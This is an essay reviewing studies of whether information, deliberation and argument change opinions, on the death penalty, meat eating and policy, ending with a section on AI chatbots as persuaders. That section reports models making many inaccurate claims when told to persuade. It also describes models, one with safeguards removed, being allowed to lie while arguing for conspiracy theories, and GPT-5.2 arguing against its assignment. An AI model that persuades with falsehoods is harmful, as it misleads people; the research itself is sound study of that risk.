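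Goyal and colleagues applied this to the 2023 poll on chatbots and to a 2022 poll on virtual worlds, which had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. Stanford ran both polls online with Meta. Tau was lower for participants than for a control group on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of 44 in 2023, so deliberation almost always increased mixing.

There was only slightly more reordering among participants than in the control group. In 2022, the typical tau was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group, so about 38 pairs in 100 reversed among participants and 35 among people who had only answered the survey twice. In 2023, about 34 and 31 pairs in 100 reversed. Most of the reordering therefore happened without any deliberation. Many people in Manchester may likewise have changed their answers for no particular reason.

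Goyal and colleagues think the extra mixing suggests that people reconsidered, since conformity would pull everyone towards the average without changing their order. But conformity to separate small groups could also reorder people. Someone at 6 whose group averages 3 may end up below someone at 5 whose group averages 7. Homogenization was weak in the 21 earlier polls, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

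Deliberation did not consistently increase agreement across the whole sample, whereas the control group, who just answered the questions again, converged slightly on nearly all of them. In 2022, the variance in participants' answers fell on 43 questions and rose on 28, and the typical fall was smaller among participants (4.0 per cent) than in the control group (6.8 per cent). In 2023, the variance fell on 40 of 44 questions, and participants converged a little more than the control group.

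### The best informed can be the furthest apart

Surveys that compare people at one point in time often find more disagreement among those who know more. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* describes an American survey by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which people who knew more science were, if anything, slightly less concerned about climate change. Their concern depended more on whether they had an egalitarian or a hierarchical view of society, and this divided the most knowledgeable people most.

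In 2017, Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found a similar pattern. Liberals and conservatives with more education or scientific knowledge were further apart on subjects including stem cell research and climate change than those with less. But scientific knowledge doesn't divide people on every subject. They found little political division over nanotechnology, which the parties have mostly not argued about.

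People can become more accurate and more divided at once. According to *Understanding factual belief polarization*, highly educated people are less likely to reject the scientific consensus on climate change, but their beliefs about it are also the most closely linked to political ideology. In a hypothetical example, 50 per cent of less educated liberals and 45 per cent of less educated conservatives accept the consensus, compared with 95 per cent of liberal graduates and 60 per cent of conservative graduates. Graduates on both sides are better informed, but the gap between them is 35 points instead of 5.

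These studies compare different people, so, as with imputation, partisanship may be the cause of the learning and not its result.

### Two studies of the death penalty

One experiment seemed to show that evidence makes people disagree more. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) chose 48 Stanford students with firm views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they don't, along with criticisms of both.

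The students found the studies more convincing when they agreed with the conclusions. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty rated the pro-deterrence study 1.4 and the other −1.8, while opponents rated them −2.1 and 0.1. This tendency to accept evidence that fits one's views and criticise the rest is called biased assimilation. The same evidence also apparently made both sides more extreme. Supporters reported becoming more favourable to the death penalty, by 1.5 points, and opponents reported becoming less favourable, by 1.7.

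Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got the same pattern. They argue that Lord and colleagues misinterpreted this pattern. Everyone in the original study saw the same mixed evidence, so there was no control group to show the effect of either piece of evidence. The students also estimated how much their own views had changed. Guess and Coppock report that no replication has found polarization when researchers compared people's answers before and after.

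Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned other participants to see different amounts of evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime. Among liberals, each study supporting deterrence raised belief in it by about 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, and each study against it lowered belief by 0.18. Among conservatives, each supporting study raised belief by 0.11, which could be chance, and each opposing study lowered it by 0.50. Neither group's beliefs moved against the evidence. People can evidently think a study is weak and still give it some weight. Participants' support for the death penalty changed less than their beliefs about deterrence, a pattern also found in many other information experiments.

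Some people do become more extreme. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) found that mixed evidence occasionally moves people from a moderate position to an extreme one. It distinguishes this from forming a view for the first time, which can look like polarization in the totals. In *Contested science*, 11.9 per cent of participants became more extreme after seeing evidence on climate change, and 8.8 per cent did so on nanotechnology.

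### The backfire effect

The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that conservatives who read a correction stating that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had. Fishkin and colleagues cite this "backfire effect" as a reason to bring partisans together instead of just sending them information.

The backfire effect has not held up as a general rule. Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, notes that Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested more than 50 corrections and found no case of backfire. Nyhan and Reifler later worked with them to test fact-checks of Trump, which did not backfire either.

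Coppock himself makes the broader claim that people on opposite sides respond to an argument or fact in the same direction and by about the same amount. In Guess and Coppock's minimum-wage experiment, videos in favour of an increase raised the minimum wage that Democrats wanted by $1.51 an hour and the one that Republicans wanted by $0.80. Videos against an increase lowered these by $1.38 and $1.05. Most such effects are small, around 5 percentage points, and a third to a half of the effect remains after ten days.

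"Parallel" is a generous word for some of these results. In another experiment, Americans read an article by a Republican senator in favour of a flat tax. Republicans became more favourable by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale and Democrats by 0.54. Both moved the same way, so nothing backfired. But Republicans had liked the idea better to begin with, and the gap between the parties grew by more than half a point. (The article also identified its author's party, which may have helped with one side and hurt with the other.)

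### How the same response can produce opposite views

Similar responses to information can produce the widening gaps that surveys find. Coppock suspects that groups disagree mainly because they hear different arguments and take cues from different leaders. A simple model shows how the first of these works. Suppose each new argument moves anybody by $b$ points towards its own side. A person who has heard $n$ arguments, a share $q$ of them in favour of a policy, has moved by

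$$b\,n\,(2q-1)$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.1, and 70 per cent of the arguments liberals hear are in favour, compared with 30 per cent of those conservatives hear. After 10 arguments each, liberals have moved up by 0.4 and conservatives down by 0.4, so they are 0.8 points apart. After 50 arguments each, they are 4 points apart. The people who follow politics most closely hear the most arguments, so they disagree most, even though everyone responds to each argument in the same way.

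In the model, learning more brings the two sides together if each hears the arguments it has missed. If both instead hear the same 20 new arguments, evenly balanced, the gap stays at 4 points. Suppose there are 50 arguments for the policy and 50 against. Liberals have heard 35 of the arguments for it and 15 of those against, and conservatives the reverse. Once everyone has heard all 100, the two sides hold the same view. This is close to Fishkin and colleagues' explanation of America in One Room, that partisans had formed their opinions without seriously considering the other side's case. It would also explain the weaker convergence on proposals that had divided the parties less.

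Real people differ in more than the arguments they have heard. If liberals and conservatives want different things, $b$ differs between them, and a gap will remain even when both know everything relevant. The parties may have moved only slightly towards each other on the environment because of such a difference, or because a weekend was too short to make up for years of one-sided reading. Party cues can also move the two parties' supporters in opposite directions, since news that Republicans support a bill tends to raise support for it among Republicans and lower it among Democrats.

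People are therefore most likely to converge when they disagree because one side hasn't heard certain facts or arguments, when the material is balanced and carries no party label, and when they discuss it in mixed groups without having to vote in public. Convergence also depends on what they hear afterward. The Dallas participants went home to their usual news and a presidential campaign, and each side again heard mostly its own arguments.

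## Do moral views change when people learn more?

Two people can oppose the death penalty for different reasons. One thinks executions kill people for nothing because they don't deter murderers. The other thinks the state should never kill a prisoner, whatever good it does. Proof that each execution prevents several murders would remove only the first person's reason.

Most moral verdicts on policy combine beliefs about facts with values. Let $d$ be the number of murders a person thinks an average execution prevents, and $a$ the weight she gives to each. Let $r$ be the weight she gives to punishing murderers as they deserve, and $c$ the weight of her objections to killing prisoners. As a simplification, she supports the death penalty if

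$$a\,d+r>c$$

Suppose $a$ is 1, $d$ is 3, $r$ is 2 and $c$ is 4. The left side is 5, which is more than $c$, so she is in favour. If she learns that executions prevent no murders, the left side falls to 2 and she should change her mind. If $r$ were 5, she could accept the same fact and remain in favour without making a mistake. Statistics can correct $d$, but $a$, $r$ and $c$ are values, and if they change at all, an argument, an example or an experience will probably be the reason.

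Other people can't easily tell what a person's moral view depends on, because people often give reasons that matter little to them. Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross surveyed 500 Californians for a study published in 1983. Most said their view of the death penalty would stay the same even if they were wrong about whether it deters crime.

### Marshall's prediction

The death penalty is the best-studied case because the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall made a prediction about it. In *Furman v. Georgia*, Marshall (1972) had to decide whether the penalty was "cruel and unusual" and therefore unconstitutional. He thought this depended on whether people would find it unacceptable "in the light of all information presently available". He considered opinion polls of little use for this because he believed that Americans knew almost nothing about the penalty.

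Marshall listed facts that he thought would turn Americans against the death penalty. He said, among other things, that execution deters no better than life imprisonment, that it costs more, and that convicted murderers are usually model prisoners. He was almost sure that these facts would convince the average citizen that the death penalty was unwise, but less sure that they would convince her it was immoral, because she might want retribution. Still, he could not believe that Americans would knowingly support "purposeless vengeance", so he concluded that the great majority would reject the death penalty. He also cited racial discrimination and the execution of innocent people to persuade anyone still hesitating.

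Cochran's *Marshall Hypotheses* sets out three claims that researchers drew from this passage: people who know more about the death penalty support it less, information about it makes people oppose it, and information has no effect on those who support it as retribution. The last claim is stronger than what Marshall wrote, since he expected the desire for retribution to give way in most people. He repeated his prediction about informed Americans in his dissent in *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), a decision that allowed executions to resume.

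His list of facts is also one-sided. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that existing studies could not show whether the death penalty raises, lowers or has no effect on the murder rate. A well-informed citizen should therefore be unsure whether it deters murder, rather than convinced that it doesn't. One-sided information can also move people toward the death penalty. In an experiment that gave 187 undergraduates material either for or against it, opponents became less opposed, while supporters did not change significantly.

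### Essays and courses

Sarat and Vidmar (1976), in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, ran the first well-known test, with 181 randomly chosen residents of Amherst, Massachusetts. In a one-hour session, each participant read one of four essays. One disputed the argument that the death penalty deters crime, another described problems such as discrimination and botched executions, a third combined the two, and the fourth was about something else. *Executing the Innocent* (Clarke, Lambert and Whitt, 2001) reports that support for the death penalty fell substantially among people who read about it, but most of them did not end up opposed to it.

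For a Canadian study, *Informed Public Opinion and Death Penalty Attitudes*, Vidmar and Dittenhoffer (1981) recruited 39 undergraduates. The experimental group read a 3,500-word essay and further material in the library, then met to discuss it. Opposition to the death penalty in this group rose from 33 to 71 per cent. If the group had 21 members, which would fit these percentages, the number opposed rose by eight.

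Robert Bohm and colleagues followed 190 students in Alabama who took a 40-hour course on the death penalty between 1985 and 1988. Support for the death penalty fell modestly, and most of the students still favoured it at the end. They had chosen to take the course, so they may have been unusually willing to reconsider their views, or unusually sure of them.

Harmon, Falco and Taylor (2022), in *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition*, surveyed 122 students before and after a semester-long course whose teacher tried to present both sides fairly. Scores on a knowledge quiz rose from 49 to 64 per cent. Opposition to the death penalty rose by 2.15 points on a scale from 11 to 55, or about 5 per cent of the scale's range. This is roughly the average change in the Manchester deliberative poll. The study had no control group, so even this small change may not be entirely due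 to the course.

The changes may also fade. Bohm found that his students' opinions tended to return to where they had started, and one of his follow-ups came more than ten years after the course. Marla Sandys found no such return among 23 students about a year after a course in which they had led many of the discussions. The shorter interval or the active discussion could explain the difference, but 23 students are too few to tell.

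Researchers disagree about which facts matter most to people's views on the death penalty. In Bohm's studies, the most important were racial discrimination and the execution of innocent people. Harmon and colleagues found that students who knew about the penalty's cost and its doubtful deterrent effect were more opposed to it than those who didn't, but they found no such difference for knowledge about innocence. Because they compared students rather than running an experiment, their results can't show that the knowledge caused the opposition.

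### Retribution and the execution of innocent people

The early studies seemed to confirm that information does not change the views of people who want retribution. In both Amherst and Alabama, people who strongly endorsed retribution changed their views little, and less than those who endorsed it weakly.

Clarke and colleagues argue that researchers had given irrelevant facts to people who support the death penalty as retribution. Someone who wants murderers to get what they deserve has no reason to care about deterrence or cost. But innocent people don't deserve to die, so that person should care a great deal about wrongful convictions.

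How much they should matter to her depends on another value. Let $q$ be the share of executed people who are innocent, and let $h$ be how bad it is to execute an innocent person, on the same scale as the good, $r$, of executing a guilty one. If retribution is her only reason, she should support the death penalty only if

$$(1-q)\,r>q\,h,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{h}{r}<\frac{1-q}{q}$$

If 1 in 100 executed people is innocent, someone who supports the death penalty because murderers deserve it should change her mind only if executing an innocent person is more than 99 times as bad as executing a murderer is good. If 4.1 in 100 are innocent, the threshold falls to about 23 times. Two people who both care about giving murderers what they deserve, and who both accept the 4.1 per cent figure, can therefore weigh a wrongful execution differently and disagree about the death penalty without either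 misunderstanding anything. Some supporters have in effect already made this judgement, since about 46 per cent of those in Ellsworth and Ross's survey believed that innocent people had been executed.

Clarke and colleagues ran a small pilot study in which people read about wrongful convictions. Most participants became somewhat less supportive, and few changed their views dramatically. The participants were a convenience sample, and the researchers only assumed that many of them were retributivists.

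*Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty on retributivists* (2023) describes a better test in Japan. The researchers asked 8,000 people for their view of the death penalty and their main reason. About 45 per cent wanted to keep it as retribution, 27 per cent as a deterrent and 12 per cent for other reasons. The researchers waited two weeks before inviting separate groups of these supporters to four experiments, so that people would not feel pressed to be consistent with a reason they had just given.

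| Information | Effect on support |
|---|---|
| Essay saying that executions don't deter crime | No clear effect |
| Story of a man imprisoned for nine years after a wrongful arrest | Fell |
| 4.1% of murder convictions are wrongful | Fell |
| 0.027%, 1% or 4.1% of murder convictions are wrongful | Rose at 1% and 4.1% |

In the first three experiments, retributivists responded no differently from other supporters. In the fourth, support among people who wanted the penalty for other reasons was 60 per cent with no information and 75 per cent after they were given the 4.1 per cent figure. Among retributivists, it rose from 79 to 88 per cent.

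The researchers suggest that supporters reacted against an attempt to persuade them. But the same figure had lowered support in the third experiment, which used a nearly identical procedure, so neither result is a sound basis for a theory. The analysis also left out everyone who answered "don't know" about the death penalty after reading the material. If information makes some supporters unsure, leaving them out hides part of its effect. With about 60 people in each group, an experiment could also easily miss a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between the responses of retributivists and other supporters.

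Across the four experiments, retributivists fairly consistently supported the death penalty more strongly than other supporters did, with or without the information. This may explain the results from Amherst and Alabama, since strong supporters can become less supportive and still favor the death penalty.

### Sato's studies in Japan

The criminologist Mai Sato also tested Japanese opinion on the death penalty, and included people who opposed it or had no view. The Death Penalty Project's *Japan's legal obligations on the use of the death penalty* (2013) describes her experiment with 1,084 people. A randomly chosen half received information on seven subjects, including miscarriages of justice, how executions take place, trends in murder and parole for life prisoners.

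| View of the death penalty | Informed group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely or probably keep it | 36% | 46% |
| Cannot say | 34% | 29% |
| Definitely or probably abolish it | 30% | 25% |

Support for the death penalty was 10 points lower in the informed group, and about half of the difference consisted of people who were undecided rather than opposed. Sato selected equal numbers of supporters, opponents and undecided people, so the percentages do not describe Japan as a whole. The gap was larger for deterrence, which 42 per cent of the control group gave as a reason for keeping the penalty, compared with 25 per cent of the informed group. Apparently, some people no longer saw deterrence as a reason for the penalty but still supported it.

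Sato also asked both groups the question from the Japanese government's survey, which offers a choice between abolishing the death penalty "under all circumstances" and accepting that it is "unavoidable in some cases". The two groups did not differ significantly on this question, though they differed clearly on the other one. The government's question gives people no way to show that they have moved from strong to hesitant support.

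In a separate study, Sato brought 50 people from the Tokyo area together for a day. They discussed the death penalty in four groups and questioned a journalist who supported it and a lawyer who opposed it. Afterwards, 30 gave the same answer as before, 11 moved towards abolition and 9 moved towards keeping the death penalty. The study's table could be read with the last two numbers swapped, but the movements nearly cancel either way. The Manchester poll had a similar result. Neither event had a control group.

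Sato's follow-up interviews show how a single fact can push a person in an unexpected direction. One firm supporter of the death penalty became more convinced when he learned that prisoners serving life sentences in Japan can be released on parole. He mainly wanted murderers to spend their lives reflecting on what they had done, and he now saw execution as the only way to prevent their release. Yet he said he would accept abolition if the country introduced life imprisonment without parole. Someone who wanted to know his informed preference would have to tell him about possible alternatives as well as the current law.

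He seems to be unusual. *The Public Opinion Myth* (2015) reports a later survey in which only 12 per cent of supporters thought Japan could abolish the death penalty if it introduced life without parole, and 71 per cent wanted to keep it even then. But 71 per cent of supporters also said they would accept abolition if the government decided on it. Only 27 per cent of all respondents thought Japan should "definitely" keep the penalty.

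The baseline for measuring an information effect depends on the question asked. In a 1967 Japanese government survey, 70 per cent opposed abolishing the death penalty in all circumstances, but only 26 per cent opposed suspending it on a trial basis and then abolishing it. This 44-point difference is more than four times the effect of the information in Sato's study.

### Eating meat

Studies of meat eating can compare what people say with what they do. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to a unit on the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each student read an article and attended a 50-minute discussion, and could also watch a related video.

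In the later questionnaire, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group.

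The receipts make this much stronger evidence than a questionnaire alone, because a student who only wanted to please her teacher had no need to change what she bought for lunch. But they cover only campus purchases, and some students may have eaten their burgers elsewhere. The researchers also could not tell whether the facts, the argument or the discussion had caused the change.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues partly separated these in a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. In three large classes, 730 students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels, and half also watched a film with footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, with no difference between those who saw the film and those who didn't, so vivid evidence of how animals live was apparently not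 needed to change opinions. Meat's share of the students' larger purchases fell from 51 to 42 per cent, but stayed constant among students who had not taken the classes.

Information can also change what students eat. Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Bustamante randomly assigned students at an American college to hear a talk on how eating meat affects health and the climate. They reported in 2023 that those who heard it were 5.6 percentage points less likely to buy a meal with meat, and that the effect had not faded after three years. Such a long follow-up is rare in this field. The talk gave students reasons to eat less meat that did not depend on caring more about animals.

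These classroom results look better than the general record. In *Meaningfully Reducing Consumption of Meat and Animal Products Is an Unsolved Problem* (2025), Seth Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur combined 41 randomized studies, with about 87,000 participants, that measured consumption at least a day after the intervention. The average reduction was 0.07 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12), equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 47 per cent. Some interventions changed menus rather than trying to persuade people, so this average doesn't isolate the effect of information. Efforts aimed only at red and processed meat had a larger effect, 0.25 standard deviations, but people can respond by eating more chicken or fish, which may improve their health without helping animals.

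### Arguments without new facts

A moral argument can change a person's mind without telling her anything new about the world. Singer asks whether you would ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in a shallow pond. He argues that if you would, and if distance makes no moral difference, you should also give up small comforts to save children far away. Most readers already know that such children exist. The argument is meant to show them that two of their judgements conflict.

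Matthew Lindauer, Peter Singer and colleagues tested a version of Singer's argument for helping distant strangers in *Comparing the Effect of Rational and Emotional Appeals on Donation Behavior* (2020). Their text added an evolutionary explanation of why people care more about those nearby, to weaken that preference. People who read it gave more to charity than a control group. The effect did not differ significantly from that of a photograph and story of one child in need, and combining the two appeals did not work significantly better than using one. Participants made only one small decision, straight after reading, so the study does not show whether the argument has a lasting effect on how much people give.

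People seem to resist reasons more when they have just committed to an answer. For *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind* (2018), Matthew Stanley and colleagues asked people to choose between two options in a moral dilemma, then showed them reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. Those who saw only opposing reasons were more likely to switch than those who saw only supporting ones, but the difference was small, and most people in every group kept their original answer. Participants also rated reasons for their choice as better than reasons against it, much as Lord and colleagues' students had favored studies of deterrence that supported their own views.

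Counterexamples may be better at changing people's minds, at least about general principles. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015), Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel studied people who agreed with the principle that one should do whatever saves the most lives. The participants then considered a case in which following it seems monstrous, such as a surgeon killing one patient to give his organs to five others. Nearly everyone rejected the killing, and afterwards they agreed less with the principle. The change lasted at least several hours.

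These last two results are compatible. Both Stanley's and Horne's participants kept their verdict about a particular case, and Horne's became less confident in a principle instead. Neither experiment shows whether a person ought to revise her verdict or her principle when the two conflict. Anyone predicting her informed moral view would have to make that choice for her, and no fact about the world would settle it.

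### Citizens' assemblies

Several governments have asked randomly selected citizens to spend weeks considering moral questions. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 members and a judge as chair, considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion over five weekends in 2016 and 2017. In the final votes, 87 per cent opposed keeping the ban in full, and 64 per cent of those voting wanted abortion to be available for any reason, most of them only up to a set number of weeks of pregnancy. In a 2018 referendum, 66 per cent of voters supported removing the ban.

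The assembly's votes don't show that its members changed their views, although many people cite this as a case in which deliberation changed a country's mind. There was no matching vote at the start, so if two thirds of the members had arrived in favour of legal abortion, the final result would look much the same. The assembly may well have persuaded politicians to hold the referendum, but the referendum result doesn't show that deliberation changed people's views either, since it came a year later and after a long campaign.

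France's Citizens' Convention on assisted dying brought together 184 people for nine weekends between December 2022 and April 2023. By the end, about 76 per cent supported allowing some form of assisted suicide or euthanasia, while the rest remained unconvinced after hearing the same doctors, patients and religious leaders. French opinion surveys had already found large majorities in favour. The result therefore suggests that a popular view can survive long discussion, but it does not show how much the discussion changed members' views.

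In England, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent research body, organised a citizens' jury on assisted dying in 2024. Of the 28 jurors who voted at the end, 20 (71 per cent) thought the law should change to allow assisted dying. Even if the jurors were a perfect random sample, the margin of error would be about 17 points either way.

They probably weren't, and neither were the members of the other two assemblies, because people can decline to attend, as they can with deliberative polls. Someone who regards abortion as murder, or as solely the woman's decision, may see little point in spending five weekends discussing it.

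### Is moral opinion harder to change?

The table gives the approximate sizes of some of these results in standard deviations, converted from percentages where necessary. It also includes two results on ordinary policy questions for comparison.

| What people received | What changed | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a policy works (Reynolds and colleagues) | Support for the policy | 0.11 |
| Facts about immigrants (Grigorieff and colleagues) | Policy preferences | 0.05 to 0.06 |
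| Facts about the death penalty (Sato's experiment) | View of the death penalty | 0.20 |
| A course on the death penalty (Harmon and colleagues) | Opposition to the death penalty | 0.18 |
| A class on meat ethics (Schwitzgebel and colleagues, first study) | Belief that factory-farmed meat is unethical | 0.38 |
| The same class | Buying meat in larger purchases | 0.18 |
| 41 studies of ways to reduce meat eating (Green and colleagues) | Consumption of meat and animal products | 0.07 |

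On these figures, moral opinions are at least as easy to change as policy opinions. Althaus's imputation results suggest the same, since his estimated shifts on gay adoption and the abortion-notification law were larger than his average. But the comparison isn't fair, because people in the first two rows read a few sentences or figures, while some in the later rows were students who spent an hour or a whole semester on one subject with a teacher. The largest effect is on a question that many students may not have thought about before. Most people have thought about the death penalty, and in the larger samples a majority usually still favoured it after learning more.

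The evidence is also weakest on the questions that depend most on values. The death-penalty experiments mainly supplied facts, and the meat classes mixed facts with argument. Lindauer's and Horne's studies come closer to testing values, but Lindauer's measured a single donation and Horne's followed people for only hours. None of these studies shows how years of learning and reflection would affect someone's view of what people deserve or how much an animal's pain counts. Among the deliberative events, only the one in Manchester and Sato's one-day event in Tokyo recorded the same people's moral views before and after, and together they had 351 participants.

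## What happens when an AI system supplies the information?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can ask people why they hold a view and respond to their reasons. In most information experiments, researchers had to pick one fact for everybody, and it often had little to do with why people held their opinions. Deliberative polls let people ask their own questions, but they need experts and a lot of everyone's time. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that AI could extend deliberation to far more people because the cost of each extra participant would be mostly computing. Researchers can already run AI conversations with tens of thousands of people.

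### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested this on 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory, a kind of belief that is notoriously hard to correct. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo replied with counter-evidence. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims true, 0.8 per cent misleading and none false.

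The effect might have come from people trusting a machine or enjoying a polite conversation, rather than from the facts. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the effect remained when people thought they were talking to a human. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, then changed one feature of the conversation at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. The first used GPT-4. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 and typically started at about 80.

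| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 points |
| Model has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model gives replies half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants know the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants think of it as a debate | 11.9 |
| Model has instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the original. It excluded reasoning as well as evidence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of new facts from that of good arguments. The comparisons were also too imprecise to reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 points, so tone or framing could still have a moderate effect.

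The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2. Belief in the theory fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about it and by 1.4 points after a conversation about something else, such as cats and dogs. A single message tailored to the person's reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, so most of the effect didn't require a conversation. Among people who began above the middle of the scale, 23 per cent ended below it, so most participants became less sure of the theory without coming to reject it.

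The conversation and control groups differed by about 13 points, or 0.88 standard deviations, which is eight times the average effect of telling people that a policy works. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage for two reasons. Only people who started at 50 or above could take part, so their first answers were bunched together, which makes any change look large in standard deviations. Conspiracy theories are also claims about facts, and information usually changes factual beliefs more than policy opinions.

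### More claims, less accuracy

The largest study of policy opinions is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, which had instructions to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. The models ranged from small open ones, such as Qwen1.5-0.5B, to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards, people's agreement with the position was typically 9.4 points higher on a 0-to-100 scale than in a control group.

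The researchers randomly assigned the models different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to a person's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

Giving the model information about the person, such as her first answer and her reasons for it, added only 0.4 points. Answering her reasons may still help, since any model can respond to what she says during the conversation. Conversations moved people 3 to 4 points further than a 200-word message from the same model. By contrast, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither tailoring nor interaction was clearly more persuasive than a generic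 message. A smaller study could easily miss a difference of 3 points.

Many of the additional claims were false. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' data were accurate, according to a fact-checking method that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

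Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive condition |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that are inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

At 0.3 points per claim, the 16.5 additional claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 additional points. Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly 5 accurate claims and 1 inaccurate one in an average conversation, and 15 or 16 accurate claims and 6 or 7 inaccurate ones in the most persuasive conversation. It's hard to say whether the most persuasive conversation leaves a person better informed, because it contains about three times as many accurate claims but seven times as many inaccurate ones.

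The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that a model that needs many facts will eventually run out of good ones.

Between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. This effect was less durable than the change in conspiracy beliefs, perhaps because people keep hearing the other side of a political argument after the conversation ends.

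People can also act differently without a matching change in their views. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 people. Conversations with AI models raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the effects on behaviour did not correlate with the effects on attitudes. Signing a petition after such a conversation is therefore poor evidence of what a person would think if better informed.

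### Voters in three countries

Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues tested conversations with AI models about candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the models had instructions to be respectful, rely on facts and acknowledge the person's views, and participants knew that the models would try to persuade them. The models included GPT-4o and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

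Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports how far AI models moved voters on a 100-point scale. Among some 2,300 Americans, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opponents of a candidate moved by about 10 points. Rand told the news agency AFP that about a third of the American effect remained after a month (*Studies*, The Star, 2025). As in Britain, models that could not use facts were much less persuasive.

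Most of the claims were accurate, but in all three countries the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for candidates on the right. A voter who talked to one model for each side would have heard both sides argued with equal confidence.

### The same model can argue either way

These experiments do not show which way people would move if they knew more. The models gave both groups of voters facts, but Trump voters moved towards Harris when a model argued for her, and Harris voters moved towards Trump when a model argued for him.

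Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) show the problem most clearly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, because their fact-checking method classed about nine in ten of the disputed theories as false. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. In most versions of the experiment, they allowed the model to lie.

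| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first row, two groups that both started at about 55 ended about 26 points apart. A researcher who saw only the group that heard the case for the theory could have mistaken its movement for an information effect. (The study also tested GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to argue for the theories and often argued against them instead. Belief fell by 14 points among people for whom it was supposed to make the case in favour.)

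The participants couldn't tell from the conversation itself. In the first experiment, people who heard the case for the theory thought they had heard stronger arguments and more new information than people who heard the case against it did. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that ask participants whether they learned something, as Minozzi and colleagues did.

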